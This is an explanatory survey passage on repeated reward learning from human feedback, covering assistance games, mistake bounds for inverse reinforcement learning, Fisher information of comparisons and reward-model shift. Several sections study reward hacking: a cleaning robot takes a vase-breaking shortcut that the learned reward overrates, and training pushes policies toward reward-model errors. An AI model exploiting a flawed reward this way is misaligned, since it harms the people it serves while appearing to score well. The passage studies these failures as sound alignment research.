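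Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, asked whether this process reliably reaches the best policy by its own measure. A standard proof in reinforcement learning compares two policies under the same reward, but here the reward changes with the policy, so they studied the shape of the objective instead. Near the starting policy it is strongly concave, meaning it curves down from a single peak, so small uphill steps lead to the best point. They could not guarantee this farther away, but they extended the guarantee to a larger, bounded region by adding a penalty that grows when the policy makes the reference model's usual responses unlikely. With the penalty, making the remaining error ten times smaller takes only slightly more than ten times as many samples.

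The proof covers policies in which only a final layer is trainable, a much simpler case than usual language model training. It shows convergence to the best value of the penalised objective, which need not correspond to the person's true reward. Wu and colleagues also tested the penalty in more realistic training, with GPT-4 comparing the model's responses to reference responses. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate rose from 23% to 34%. For the smaller Phi-3, it rose from 15% to 30%, but ties became rarer and losses also rose, from 25% to 30%. Phi-3's average score relative to the reference got slightly worse.

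*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* extends this kind of guarantee to policies and value estimates that use neural networks, without needing second derivatives. It estimates the policy's response from the difference between two nearby policies, divided by the distance between them. Dividing by a small distance magnifies errors, so an error of 0.01 in the difference becomes 0.1 if the policies are 0.1 apart. Much of the analysis therefore concerns keeping value estimates accurate while the reward and the policy both change. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) points out that most existing analyses don't cover policies with side constraints, such as a limit on harmful actions.

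Repeated comparisons can also be used without inferring a reward. One of the algorithms in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses people's comparisons to estimate directly how to change the policy. It inverts the preference formula, so that the share of people who prefer a rollout from a slightly altered policy gives that rollout's lead in score. Averaging many such leads shows whether the alteration helped. The algorithm asks people repeatedly, but describing it as a sequence of IRL problems would add a reward-inference step that it doesn't perform.

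### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In a sequence of separate rounds, the person answers questions and the machine learns from the answers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a person and a robot acting together in a game. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers now often call such games *assistance games*. The robot aims to maximize the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, without adopting the person's desires as its own. For example, a robot that sees someone drink coffee every morning learns to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

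Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if no further information is coming, the robot should act on the average of the rewards it considers possible. The garden is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 2, which averages 1.25, so the robot should go there instead of to the kitchen, which is worth 1. But if it can ask first, it can choose the garden when that is worth 2 and the kitchen when the garden is worth 0.5, for an average of 1.5. A truthful answer therefore adds an average of 0.25 for each step the robot spends in the chosen room, and the robot should ask if the total gain is greater than the reward lost by asking. Standard policy training doesn't include this calculation. Each round trains the policy on the current reward as though no more answers were coming, and the developers decide whether to ask.

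The person's behaviour changes too, because they have a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then infer a general preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

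This shows that ordinary IRL is a special case in which the person acts as if the robot weren't there, and that people who understand the robot should often act otherwise. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot learned a better reward from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. A similar mismatch could arise with comparisons. The Enduro raters who rewarded progress towards overtaking may have been teaching as much as reporting which clip was better, and a reward model that treats every answer as a report can't distinguish the two.

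Teaching works only if the robot interprets it correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of strategies for a person and robot who have coordinated in advance, but acknowledge that nobody can program the person to follow their half. Their original game also keeps the person's reward fixed, as the sequence of IRL problems does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this by letting preferences differ from one round to the next. It measures *assistance regret*, the gap between the reward the pair received and the reward the best joint strategy in hindsight would have received, and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for such repeated games.

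Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the person's strategy is fixed, the robot's problem reduces to an ordinary decision problem in which part of the state, the person's reward, is hidden. Learning about the reward is useful because it helps the robot act well, and the robot can learn from any source of evidence. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* infers preferences from how people have left a place before the robot arrives. Maximising the inferred reward alone would favour leaving everything as it is, so Shah uses that reward as a prior and updates it through later interaction.

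*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to building houses in the video game Minecraft, where only the human player knows which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs is the goal. A standard PPO assistant was no help, and mostly learned to build nothing. The paper's system predicts the player's actions and the likely rewards, and uses those predictions to plan. With its help, a simulated player needed 158 building actions instead of 200 and completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. It also reduced the number of actions that real players needed. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player removed one block, the assistant removed the rest of the extra layer. A method that retrains a reward model could not have used that correction until the next round.

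Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games also remove an incentive to deceive, because the assistant receives the person's true reward rather than their approval. But training then requires a source of that true reward and a model of the person. In Minecraft, the program can count correct blocks because it has the intended house on file, and developers can model the player from recorded human play. For summaries or conversations, a developer would first need realistic simulated users and a way to score how well the assistant had served them.

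## How many corrections does a learner need in theory?

The loop described so far might never end, because each new policy could make new mistakes for the person to correct. Amin and colleagues proved that in a simplified version of the problem the learner needs only a finite number of corrections, and they calculated the maximum. In their version the person corrects the learner with demonstrations instead of comparisons, which matters a good deal.

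The person has a hidden reward θ, which gives each state a number between −1 and 1 and stays the same in every task. Each task adds a known reward R and has its own environment, meaning its own starting states and rules for where actions lead. In the parking example, R is the points for parking and θ is the concern for other drivers. Adding the same constant to every state's value in θ doesn't change which policy is best, so Amin and colleagues set the value of one *reference state* to 0.

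For each task, the agent proposes a policy. A policy's value is the discounted average of θ + R per step, and its *loss* is how far that value falls below the best policy's. The person accepts the policy if its loss is below a tolerance ε. If the loss is above ε, the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy. The agent never learns how large the loss was.

### When the learner chooses the tasks

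An agent that can design its own tasks can learn θ very quickly. In Amin and colleagues' design, every state offers a choice between staying there forever and moving permanently to a reference state worth 0. The person stays if θ + R is positive in that state and leaves if it is negative. By choosing R, the agent can therefore find out whether θ in that state is above or below any given number.

Suppose the state is a balcony worth 0.3. The agent knows only that the value lies between −1 and 1, so it tests the midpoint by setting R to 0. The person stays, so the balcony is worth at least 0. The agent then sets R to −0.5. The total is −0.2 and the person leaves, so the balcony is worth at most 0.5. With R at −0.25, the total is 0.05 and the person stays, so the value lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each task halves the interval, so after seven tasks its width has fallen from 2 to about 0.016 and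 its midpoint is less than 0.01 from the true value. In general, the number of demonstrations needed to get within ε of the true value grows only with log(1/ε).

Seven tasks would also be enough for a house with a thousand rooms, even though R can differ from room to room. A demonstrated policy shows what the person would do in every room, so the agent runs a thousand binary searches at once. But each demonstration then has to include a thousand decisions. If the person could show only one rollout at a time, each rollout would show their decision in only one room, so the agent would need seven thousand rollouts.

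The year before, Amin and Singh had reached the same logarithmic count by changing only the environment, with no task reward. They also found that when a learner has to pick from a fixed list of environments, always picking the one expected to rule out the most rewards is within logarithmic factors of the best possible plan.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses a different rule and needs only rollouts. The learner keeps a probability for each possible reward and picks the environment where its best policy has the largest expected loss. In one example, the person walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. Repeating the same maze would show only the nearest goal. With newly chosen mazes, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava. The rule also saves effort by ignoring uncertainty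 about places that no good policy would visit in any of the available environments.

### When the tasks are arbitrary

A household robot or self-driving car usually can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which an adversary picks each task after seeing everything the agent has done.

A policy's *occupancy vector* x lists the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state. The policy's value is (θ + R)·x, which is each state's reward times its share, summed over all states. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a vector. The number of unknowns, d, is one less than the number of states, because the reference state is fixed. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features instead.

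The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that always contains the true reward. It then works as follows:

1. It takes the centre c of the ellipsoid as its estimate of θ and proposes the policy with the highest value of (c + R)·x.
2. If the person corrects it, it discards the half of the ellipsoid that the correction rules out.
3. It draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues from the new centre.

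To see why a correction rules out half, let x be the proposed policy and x\* the demonstrated one. The person objected, so

(θ + R)·(x\* − x) > ε.

The agent thought x was at least as good, so

(c + R)·(x\* − x) ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(θ − c)·(x\* − x) > ε.

The task reward has dropped out, and the true reward must lie on one side of a flat cut through the centre.

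The number of mistakes is limited because each cut shrinks the ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid cannot shrink below a certain size. By a standard result, each cut leaves at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the previous volume. With ten unknowns (d = 10), each cut therefore reduces the volume by at least 4.4%. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, which is just large enough to contain every θ with entries between −1 and 1.

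The tolerance ε sets a lower limit on the size of the set of surviving rewards. If a cut discards some reward θ′, then (θ′ − c)·(x\* − x) is negative, and so (θ − θ′)·(x\* − x) is greater than ε. The entries of an occupancy vector are shares of time, so the absolute entries of x\* − x add up to at most 2. Therefore θ′ differs from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one state, and any reward within ε/2 of θ in every state survives. Even if θ lies in a corner of the original range, the surviving rewards include every point in a ball of radius ε/4.

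The volume can therefore fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. If M is the number of mistakes, then M/(2(d+1)) ≤ d ln(4√d/ε), or

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 220 × ln(126.5), or about 1,065 mistakes. Making the tolerance ten times stricter (ε = 0.01) raises the limit only to about 1,571, but doubling the number of unknowns (d = 20) while keeping ε at 0.1 raises it to about 4,357. The limit holds for any number of tasks, but it doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so an agent that has behaved well for ten years may still make more.

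### How much lower could the number be?

Amin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm makes at least order d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In their proof, an adversary uses the binary search against the agent. Each task concerns one state, and the agent must either take that state's reward or take nothing. The adversary sets R so that, given everything the agent knows, the total reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the agent errs about half the time whatever its method. One pass through all d states causes about d/2 mistakes and halves each interval, and the adversary can repeat this until the intervals are about as narrow as the tolerance.

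For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the proof of the lower bound guarantees only about five mistakes, far fewer than the upper limit of 1,065. Most of the gap comes from using ellipsoids. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) studies a map service that recommends a route and then sees which one the user takes. Its learner cuts through the centre of gravity of the set of rewards that still fit the user's choices. Branko Grünbaum proved that any such cut removes at least 37% of the volume, in any number of dimensions. Using these cuts in the argument above lowers the limit in the example from 1,065 mistakes to 80 and makes it proportional to d log(1/ε), the same order as the lower bound. But finding a centre of gravity in many dimensions takes far more computation than updating an ellipsoid.

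Voting among candidate rewards can achieve the same order. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that, with a finite list of candidates, the number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gives a version that is easy to follow when each candidate rates options as either good or bad. All N candidates start with weight 1/N, and the learner picks the option with the most weight behind it. After seeing the person's choice, the learner deletes every candidate that rates that choice bad, and doubles the weight of those that rate it good but rate the learner's own pick bad. The total weight never rises above 1, because the learner's pick had at least as much weight behind it as the person's choice. The true candidate's weight doubles with every mistake, so the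 learner can make at most log₂ N mistakes, which is 19 for a million candidates.

Dewasurendra extends this to continuous rewards by running such votes at every level of precision at once. The method tolerates imperfect demonstrations, with an added loss proportional to the value the person's own choices lose. In a test built from the film ratings of ten people, whose highest-rated films served as the demonstrations, the learner lost less in total than the demonstrations did, as measured by a reward fitted to each person's ratings. But the number of votes the method must count grows very rapidly with d, and the method chooses options directly without forming a single estimate of the reward.

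Most of this later work lets the learner see the person's choice every time and measures the total loss over all tasks, which could become large through an unlimited number of small losses. The learner in *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021), like that of Amin and colleagues, skips the ellipsoid update when its decision was nearly optimal, and its total loss grows with d⁴ log T after T tasks. Gollapudi and colleagues reduced this to d log T. In 2026, Dewasurendra proved a limit of order d, the first limit independent of T that is neither exponential in d nor reliant on restrictions on the options.

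*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) then reached the same order with a simple, fast update. An AI system found the proof from a single prompt. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the limit to order √d, the smallest possible, but without a fast algorithm. Within weeks, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gave a fast algorithm that Sakaue's result lacked. Its learner moves its estimate after each correction, taking shorter steps in directions where it has already had many corrections. If the estimate later drifts far from where it was when a correction came, that correction no longer shortens the steps. The total loss stays below 13√d, or about 40 for ten unknowns, when rewards and options are vectors of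 length at most 1.

### Few mistakes do not mean a known reward

An agent can stop making mistakes without learning the reward. If every task is the same, for example, it can copy the first demonstration and never err again, even though many rewards would explain that demonstration. The limit on mistakes therefore applies only to the agent's behaviour in the tasks it faces.

Amin and colleagues do prove a link in the other direction. If no possible task could make the agent err any more, its estimate is within ε of the truth in every state. Otherwise an adversary could set R to −c, which cancels the agent's estimate and makes every policy look equally good to the agent. The person's preference would then depend only on the error in the estimate, and the agent could choose wrongly. But an agent that doesn't choose its tasks can't bring itself to the point where no task could make it err, and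 can't tell whether it has got there.

If the agent can choose the task reward but not the environment, some parts of the person's reward stay hidden. For example, it might be able to reward a robot for visiting any room but not move the doors. If no door leads to the garden, no task reward can reveal what the garden is worth. If every policy spends equal time in the kitchen and the pantry, the person's choices can reveal only the sum of the two rooms' values. In general, the agent can learn nothing about a combination of rewards that adds the same amount to every policy's value. Where the policies differ only slightly, it can learn something, but the accuracy that Amin and colleagues can guarantee gets worse in proportion as the differences shrink. The hidden parts matter only once the environment changes, as when someone moves a door in the earlier garden example.

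The usual remedy is to watch the person in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues explain why this helps when people act partly at random, which makes the frequency of each action informative. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n unknowns. With three rooms and two actions, for example, there are six rewards to find and the policy gives three independent numbers. A second environment, or the same one with a different discount factor, gives another three. If the two cases differ enough, the reward can be determined up to a constant.

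*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when two environments are too similar to identify the reward. Moving reward around within an environment can leave the best policy unchanged, for instance when a bonus for entering a room is subtracted on leaving. If such a change leaves the best policy the same in both environments, the second can't reveal it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that one person in a changing environment could replace several people in different ones, if that person adapts to the changes. However, as the paper notes, real people don't follow the exact model of randomness that these proofs assume.

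### Learning from single rollouts

A passenger can't see a car's policy, only a single journey, which may go well or badly by luck. In a second version of their problem, Amin and colleagues therefore have the person judge individual actions. An action is an error if taking it and then behaving perfectly would be worth at least ε less than behaving perfectly from the start.

The person then takes over from the state where the agent erred, because a new rollout from the beginning might never reach the difficult situation. If the car handled an icy bridge badly, a demonstration on a dry road won't help. Starting again can also mislead the agent. Suppose the car errs mostly on empty roads, where it still makes good time. The person demonstrates only after these errors, but a fresh journey may run into heavy traffic and score worse than the car did. An agent comparing the two would conclude that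 its own driving was better.

Even from the right state, a single demonstration can be misleading by chance, and a cut based on it could discard the true reward. The agent therefore waits until it has made a batch of errors, averages the demonstrations and makes one cut. The batch size grows with 1/ε², which brings the limit on total errors to order d²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Making the tolerance ε ten times stricter now raises the limit about a hundredfold, compared with an increase of only about half when the person could demonstrate whole policies.

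### Could a person give these corrections?

The guarantee depends on a person who notices every policy with a loss above ε and can then show the best one. Amin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the person only has to say whether a policy is acceptable, and a shortfall they don't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake.

Conference reviewers mostly favoured the paper by Amin and colleagues, but one wanted a concrete example to back up the word "reasonable". The same reviewer pointed out that an action can be a bad error in a state the policy almost never reaches, so the version with single rollouts may count mistakes that hardly affect the policy's overall value. The person therefore has to enforce a stricter standard in that version. Another reviewer found it hard to judge whether the method would be practical for interesting problems, and a third asked for experiments,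 which the paper lacks.

The doubt about supervision is the most serious of these. To recognise a loss above ε, the person must know roughly how well the best policy would do, and be able to carry that policy out. Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons because people often can't demonstrate what they want. The theorem still holds if unnoticed mistakes don't count, but the person loses just as much from them.

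Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, call the required feedback unrealistic and remove it. In their *observational* repeated IRL, the robot only watches the person do a series of tasks, without proposing anything or receiving corrections. They also drop the assumption that the robot knows how much each task matters to the person. The reward in task i is θ + kᵢRᵢ, where the robot knows Rᵢ but must infer both the weight kᵢ and θ. To choose among the many rewards that fit, they use a wide-margin rule like that of Ng and Russell.

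They tried this with four people, who exercised with a robot's guidance about twice a day for a working week. Before each session, the robot passed on a physical therapist's advice, which served as the task reward, and people then chose freely among 16 exercises. The system got better at predicting how long the next session would last as it saw more sessions. It also learned, for example, that one participant liked standing exercises and back exercises. This is modest evidence, since prediction was the only available test of the inferred preferences. Watching also gives a robot less information than being corrected, because a robot that never proposes anything can't find out which of its own plans the person would reject. Woodworth and colleagues give no limit on how many mistakes such a robot could make.

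### From demonstrations to comparisons

Comparisons require less of the person, and part of the proof still applies. If someone compares rollouts A and B without error, the answer gives the sign of (θ + R)·(x_A − x_B), so it also divides the possible rewards with a flat cut. If the learner picks two rollouts that its central estimate scores equally, the cut goes through the centre and the volume of possible rewards shrinks as before.

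With comparisons, the proof loses its lower limit on the volume. A demonstration came only after a loss greater than ε, so no cut removed the rewards closest to the true one. Two rollouts in a comparison may differ in true value by almost nothing, and the cut can then pass arbitrarily close to the true reward. The proof still limits the number of cuts only if the learner makes them just when the rollouts differ in true value by more than ε, but the person's answer doesn't show how large the difference is.

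A comparison also shows only the better of two options, not the best one available. Gollapudi and colleagues studied a similar kind of feedback, in which the learner shows a short list and the person picks something at least as good as everything on it. With two options on the list and a very large number of others available, any learner can suffer a total loss that grows exponentially with d. This is compatible with the limit from Cai and colleagues, which also requires only that the person's choice be at least as good as the learner's, because the two papers measure loss differently. Cai and colleagues measure it against what the person chose, while Gollapudi and colleagues measure it against the best option available. If the person sees only poor options, the loss can be zero by the first measure and large by the second.

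Noise does more damage, because one wrong answer can cut away the true reward and the ellipsoid method cannot recover it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers a rollout whose reward is 0.1 higher only 52.5% of the time, so a majority vote would need roughly 1,100 answers to be right with 95% probability. The best cuts come from asking about pairs that the learner scores equally. As its estimate improves, the person more often finds those pairs nearly equal too, so these questions get the noisiest answers. Some later methods tolerate imperfect choices. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025), the limit on total loss rises gradually with the value lost through the person's choices. Guarantees for noisy comparisons also exist, but they rely on statistical estimation instead of permanent cuts.

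The geometry also depends on the reward being linear in its unknowns. In a neural reward model, the weights that fit the answers don't form an ellipsoid, and an answer doesn't make a flat cut through them. Dewasurendra's limit covers neural networks, but it grows in proportion to the number of weights, so it would allow billions of mistakes for a reward model with 6 billion weights.

The last difficulty is that the questions come from the current policy. The proof requires the person to demonstrate the best policy whenever the agent's policy is bad enough. But when both rollouts in a comparison come from the same policy, they can share a fault that neither answer exposes. If the robot always turns left, both rollouts end in the kitchen, and the person never gets to say that they prefer the garden. The tasks can still depend on what the agent did before, since the proof allows an adversary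 to choose them.

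## How does a new policy change what the learner needs to ask?

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot values each unit of dirt it collects at +1 and each vase it breaks at −5. The learner starts with the correct two features, dirt and vases, but has to infer their weights from the owner's comparisons of clips. In the first round, the robot stays in the middle of the room and never breaks anything. The owner prefers clips in which it collects more dirt, so the learner fits weights of 1 for dirt and 0 for vases, or (1, 0) for short.

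Fitting changes each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two clips. No clip contains a broken vase, so the vase weight stays at its starting value of 0. A weight of −5 or +20 would fit the answers equally well, so the 0 is not evidence that the owner is indifferent to vases.

The robot then trains on this reward and finds a shortcut along a crowded shelf:

| Route | Dirt collected | Vases broken | True value | Score under the fitted reward |
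|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The fitted reward scores the shortcut 1 higher than the alternative, so under the Bradley-Terry model it predicts that the owner will prefer the shortcut 73% of the time. The shortcut's true reward is 4 lower, and the owner actually prefers it 1.8% of the time.

The developers could have asked about vases at the start, but only because this example has two features. A real house contains thousands of things that a robot could damage, and the developers would have to guess which ones the robot would reach under a future policy. Once the robot takes the shortcut, they know to ask whether one more unit of dirt is worth a broken vase.

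### What a comparison reveals about each weight

*Fisher information* measures how tightly a set of answers constrains the weights. For comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give it as

I = Σ p(1 − p) δδᵀ.

The sum runs over all comparisons. The vector δ is the difference between the two rollouts' features, and p is the probability that the person prefers the first rollout. The outer product δδᵀ is a table with δᵢδⱼ in row i and column j. With plenty of data, the inverse of I gives the variances of the fitted weights. Neural reward models are more complicated, but their last layer usually computes a weighted sum, and Shen and colleagues apply the formula to that layer.

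Suppose the owner made 100 comparisons in round one, each between clips that differ by one unit of dirt. Then δ = (1, 0), p = 0.73 and p(1 − p) = 0.197. Writing the table row by row, with a semicolon between rows,

I = 100 × 0.197 × [1, 0; 0, 0] = [19.7, 0; 0, 0].

The dirt weight has a standard error of 1/√19.7, or about 0.23. The vase entry is zero and would stay zero no matter how many more comparisons of this kind were added.

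Comparing the shortcut with the safe route gives δ = (1, 1), because the shortcut has one more unit of dirt and one more broken vase. The owner's true p is 0.018, so each comparison adds 0.0177 to every entry of the table. After 100 of them,

I = [21.4, 1.8; 1.8, 1.8],

and the vase weight has a standard error of about 0.8.

Each of these answers adds little information because the owner's choice is nearly certain. Shen and colleagues compare such questions to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. But the learner doesn't need an exact vase weight to stop the robot from taking the shortcut. If the weight were 0, the owner would choose the safe route 27% of the time, and if it were −5, 98% of the time. Choosing the safe route five times in a row therefore favours −5 over 0 by about 650 to 1. It hardly distinguishes −5 from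 −10, since both predict the safe route almost every time. The difference matters only if a later policy takes a route with, say, seven more units of dirt and one broken vase, which would be worth taking at −5 but not at −10. The developers would then need to ask the owner about that route.

The new comparisons are also not enough by themselves. Since δ = (1, 1), they constrain only the sum of the two weights, which is −4. Weights of (−2, −2) would fit them just as well as (1, −5), but would make the robot avoid dirt. The learner needs the answers from round one to rule out (−2, −2).

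The developers also have to choose carefully which rollouts to pair. If the new policy takes the shortcut half the time, half of the pairs drawn from it compare the two routes, but if it takes the shortcut 99% of the time, only about 2% do. Most of the remaining pairs show a broken vase in both rollouts, with no difference to compare. Pairing new rollouts with older ones avoids this problem.

### Why training finds the gaps

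Training on the reward model's scores favours rollouts that the model overrates, so the robot didn't find the shortcut by bad luck. Suppose 100 rollouts are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring rollout will score about 2.5 too high on average. With 10,000 rollouts, it will score almost 3.9 too high.

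Asking about the new policy's rollouts helps the person find behavior that the fitted reward overestimates, but underestimated behavior stays hidden because the policy doesn't produce it. Suppose another route collects one unit of dirt and recovers a lost ring that the owner values at 4. The route is worth 5, but the fitted reward gives it 1, so the trained robot doesn't take it and the owner never gets to compare it with other routes.

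In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found a gap of this kind in a reward learned from perfect labels. In their simple grid world, an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. They trained a network to predict this reward on an expert's rollouts, so neither human error nor noise can explain the gap. The network's output was close to 1 whenever no goal was visible. This worked on the training data because the goal disappeared from view only when the agent stood on it. But the output stayed close to 1 when the researchers erased the goal from the picture, and it became negative when they added many goals.

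An error like this does harm only if a policy can exploit it. Michaud and colleagues also trained policies in a version of the grid with goals in both corners, where the learned reward gave clearly wrong values, and those policies did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. They point out that the result would be different if the grid contained an object that removed every goal when touched. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward. They did not run this test, but the prediction follows directly from what the network had learned.

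Of the Meta chat models that Nie and colleagues describe, V12 was the only public release that failed to improve engagement. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored V12's responses higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the public trial, the team's measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. V12 also used far more emojis than most earlier versions. The team changed the annotators' instructions and the mix of training data, and later versions used fewer emojis. Nie and colleagues don't show that emojis caused the drop in engagement. The team learned of the problem from the user trial and a count of emojis, since the annotators' comparisons had not revealed it before release.

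Imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions without inferring a reward, has a similar problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a program trained only on situations the expert reached may err with probability ε in each of them, yet make up to T²ε errors over T steps, because one error leads to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it could err at every step. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner runs its own policy, the expert gives the right action for the situations it reaches, and the learner is trained again on these answers and all the earlier data. The number of errors then grows roughly in proportion to T. In a racing game, more laps driven by the expert didn't help, because they were all alike and never showed how to recover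 from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary learner often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's learner also got stuck, but the expert then showed it how to get free. Repeated reward learning also collects new answers about each new policy, but it differs in two ways. An imitator reaches unfamiliar situations by accident, whereas training on a reward model pushes a policy towards the reward model's errors that raise its score. The person also gives less information than DAgger's expert, saying only which of two rollouts is better instead of supplying the right action.

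### Measuring the mismatch

How wrong a reward model is about a new policy depends on how wrong it was on its own training data and on how much the policy's rollouts differ from that data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that separates these two causes. Let L be the reward model's mean squared error on the kinds of rollouts that it was trained on. The gap between the new policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most

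C√L, where C² = Σ D_new(y)²/D_train(y).

D_new(y) is the share of rollout y among the new policy's rollouts, and D_train(y) is its share in the training data. If the two shares are the same, C is 1. C is large when the new policy often produces rollouts that are rare in the training data.

Suppose 1% of the training rollouts were shortcuts and 99% were safe routes, and the reward model still scored the shortcut 5 too high. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, so √L is only 0.5 and the model looks fairly accurate. If the new policy always takes the shortcut, C² is 1/0.01 = 100 and C is 10. The bound is 10 × 0.5 = 5, exactly the error on the shortcut. If the developers then collect new data until half of the rollouts are shortcuts, C falls to √2, or about 1.4. But if the reward model still scores the shortcut 5 too high, √L rises to about 3.5 and the bound is still 5. The new data makes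 the error visible straight away, since it now affects half of the rollouts, but the error is removed only when the model learns from the person's answers.

In the original example, the data contained no shortcuts. The formula for C then divides by zero, and the theorem excludes such cases by assumption. The zero in the information table reflects the same gap, because accuracy on data with no broken vases implies nothing about vases.

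The bound is more useful for explaining the problem than for predicting its size. If the data came from the starting policy and the new policy is K nats away from it, then C is by definition at least e^(K/2). At 10 nats, C is at least 148, so a typical error of 0.05 on the training data would give a bound above 7. But Tang and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1. They also note that developers can't usually measure L, because comparisons don't reveal the true reward of a rollout. The bound also describes the worst case. In Michaud's grid with two goals, the policy did well even though the learned reward was badly wrong.

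Tang and colleagues split C further, into one part for changes in the prompts and another for changes in the policy. This split matters for interpreting real data, such as Nie and colleagues' tests of their reward models on successive batches of comparisons. The reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from that month's batch, but on only 56–58% of pairs from the next three. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves instead of reading finished conversations, its accuracy on later batches was 50–51%, no better than guessing. Retraining with each new batch raised accuracy on that batch to 72–74% for finished conversations and 63–67% for live ones. The reward model therefore went out of date within weeks and new comparisons brought it up to date, but it's unclear how much of the change came from the new policies, because users' conversations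 and the product also changed between batches.

The policy also affects how much the learner can learn from the next batch of questions. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a simple family of policies whose probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features. The target policy is the one that would be best under the true reward and the KL penalty. *Coverage* is how well the rollouts people are asked about represent those of the target policy, and a larger number C\* means poorer coverage. If all the rollouts come from the starting policy, getting within a distance ε of the target can take a number of comparisons proportional to C\*/ε². If each batch comes from the latest policy, the number is proportional to about C\* log(1/ε), plus a separate term of order 1/ε² that doesn't depend on C\*. For ε = 0.1,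 the factor multiplying C\* falls from 100 to about 2.3, ignoring constants.

Repeated asking takes less data because each batch brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the rollouts that matter. But the first batch still has to be at least about as large as C\*, because the starting policy may rarely produce those rollouts. With a smaller first batch, the policy may not improve at all. The proof also assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

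### When the rollouts become too alike

Suppose the owner's answers have corrected the vase weight and the robot now always takes the safe route. Two of its rollouts might differ by only a tenth of a unit of dirt, so δ = (0.1, 0) and p = 0.525. The answer is almost as uncertain as it can be, but the comparison adds only 0.0025 to the dirt entry, about 1/79 of what a one-unit difference added in round one. A comparison is informative only if the answer is uncertain and the difference in features is large. Because the robot's rollouts no longer contain broken vases, new answers again add nothing to the vase entry.

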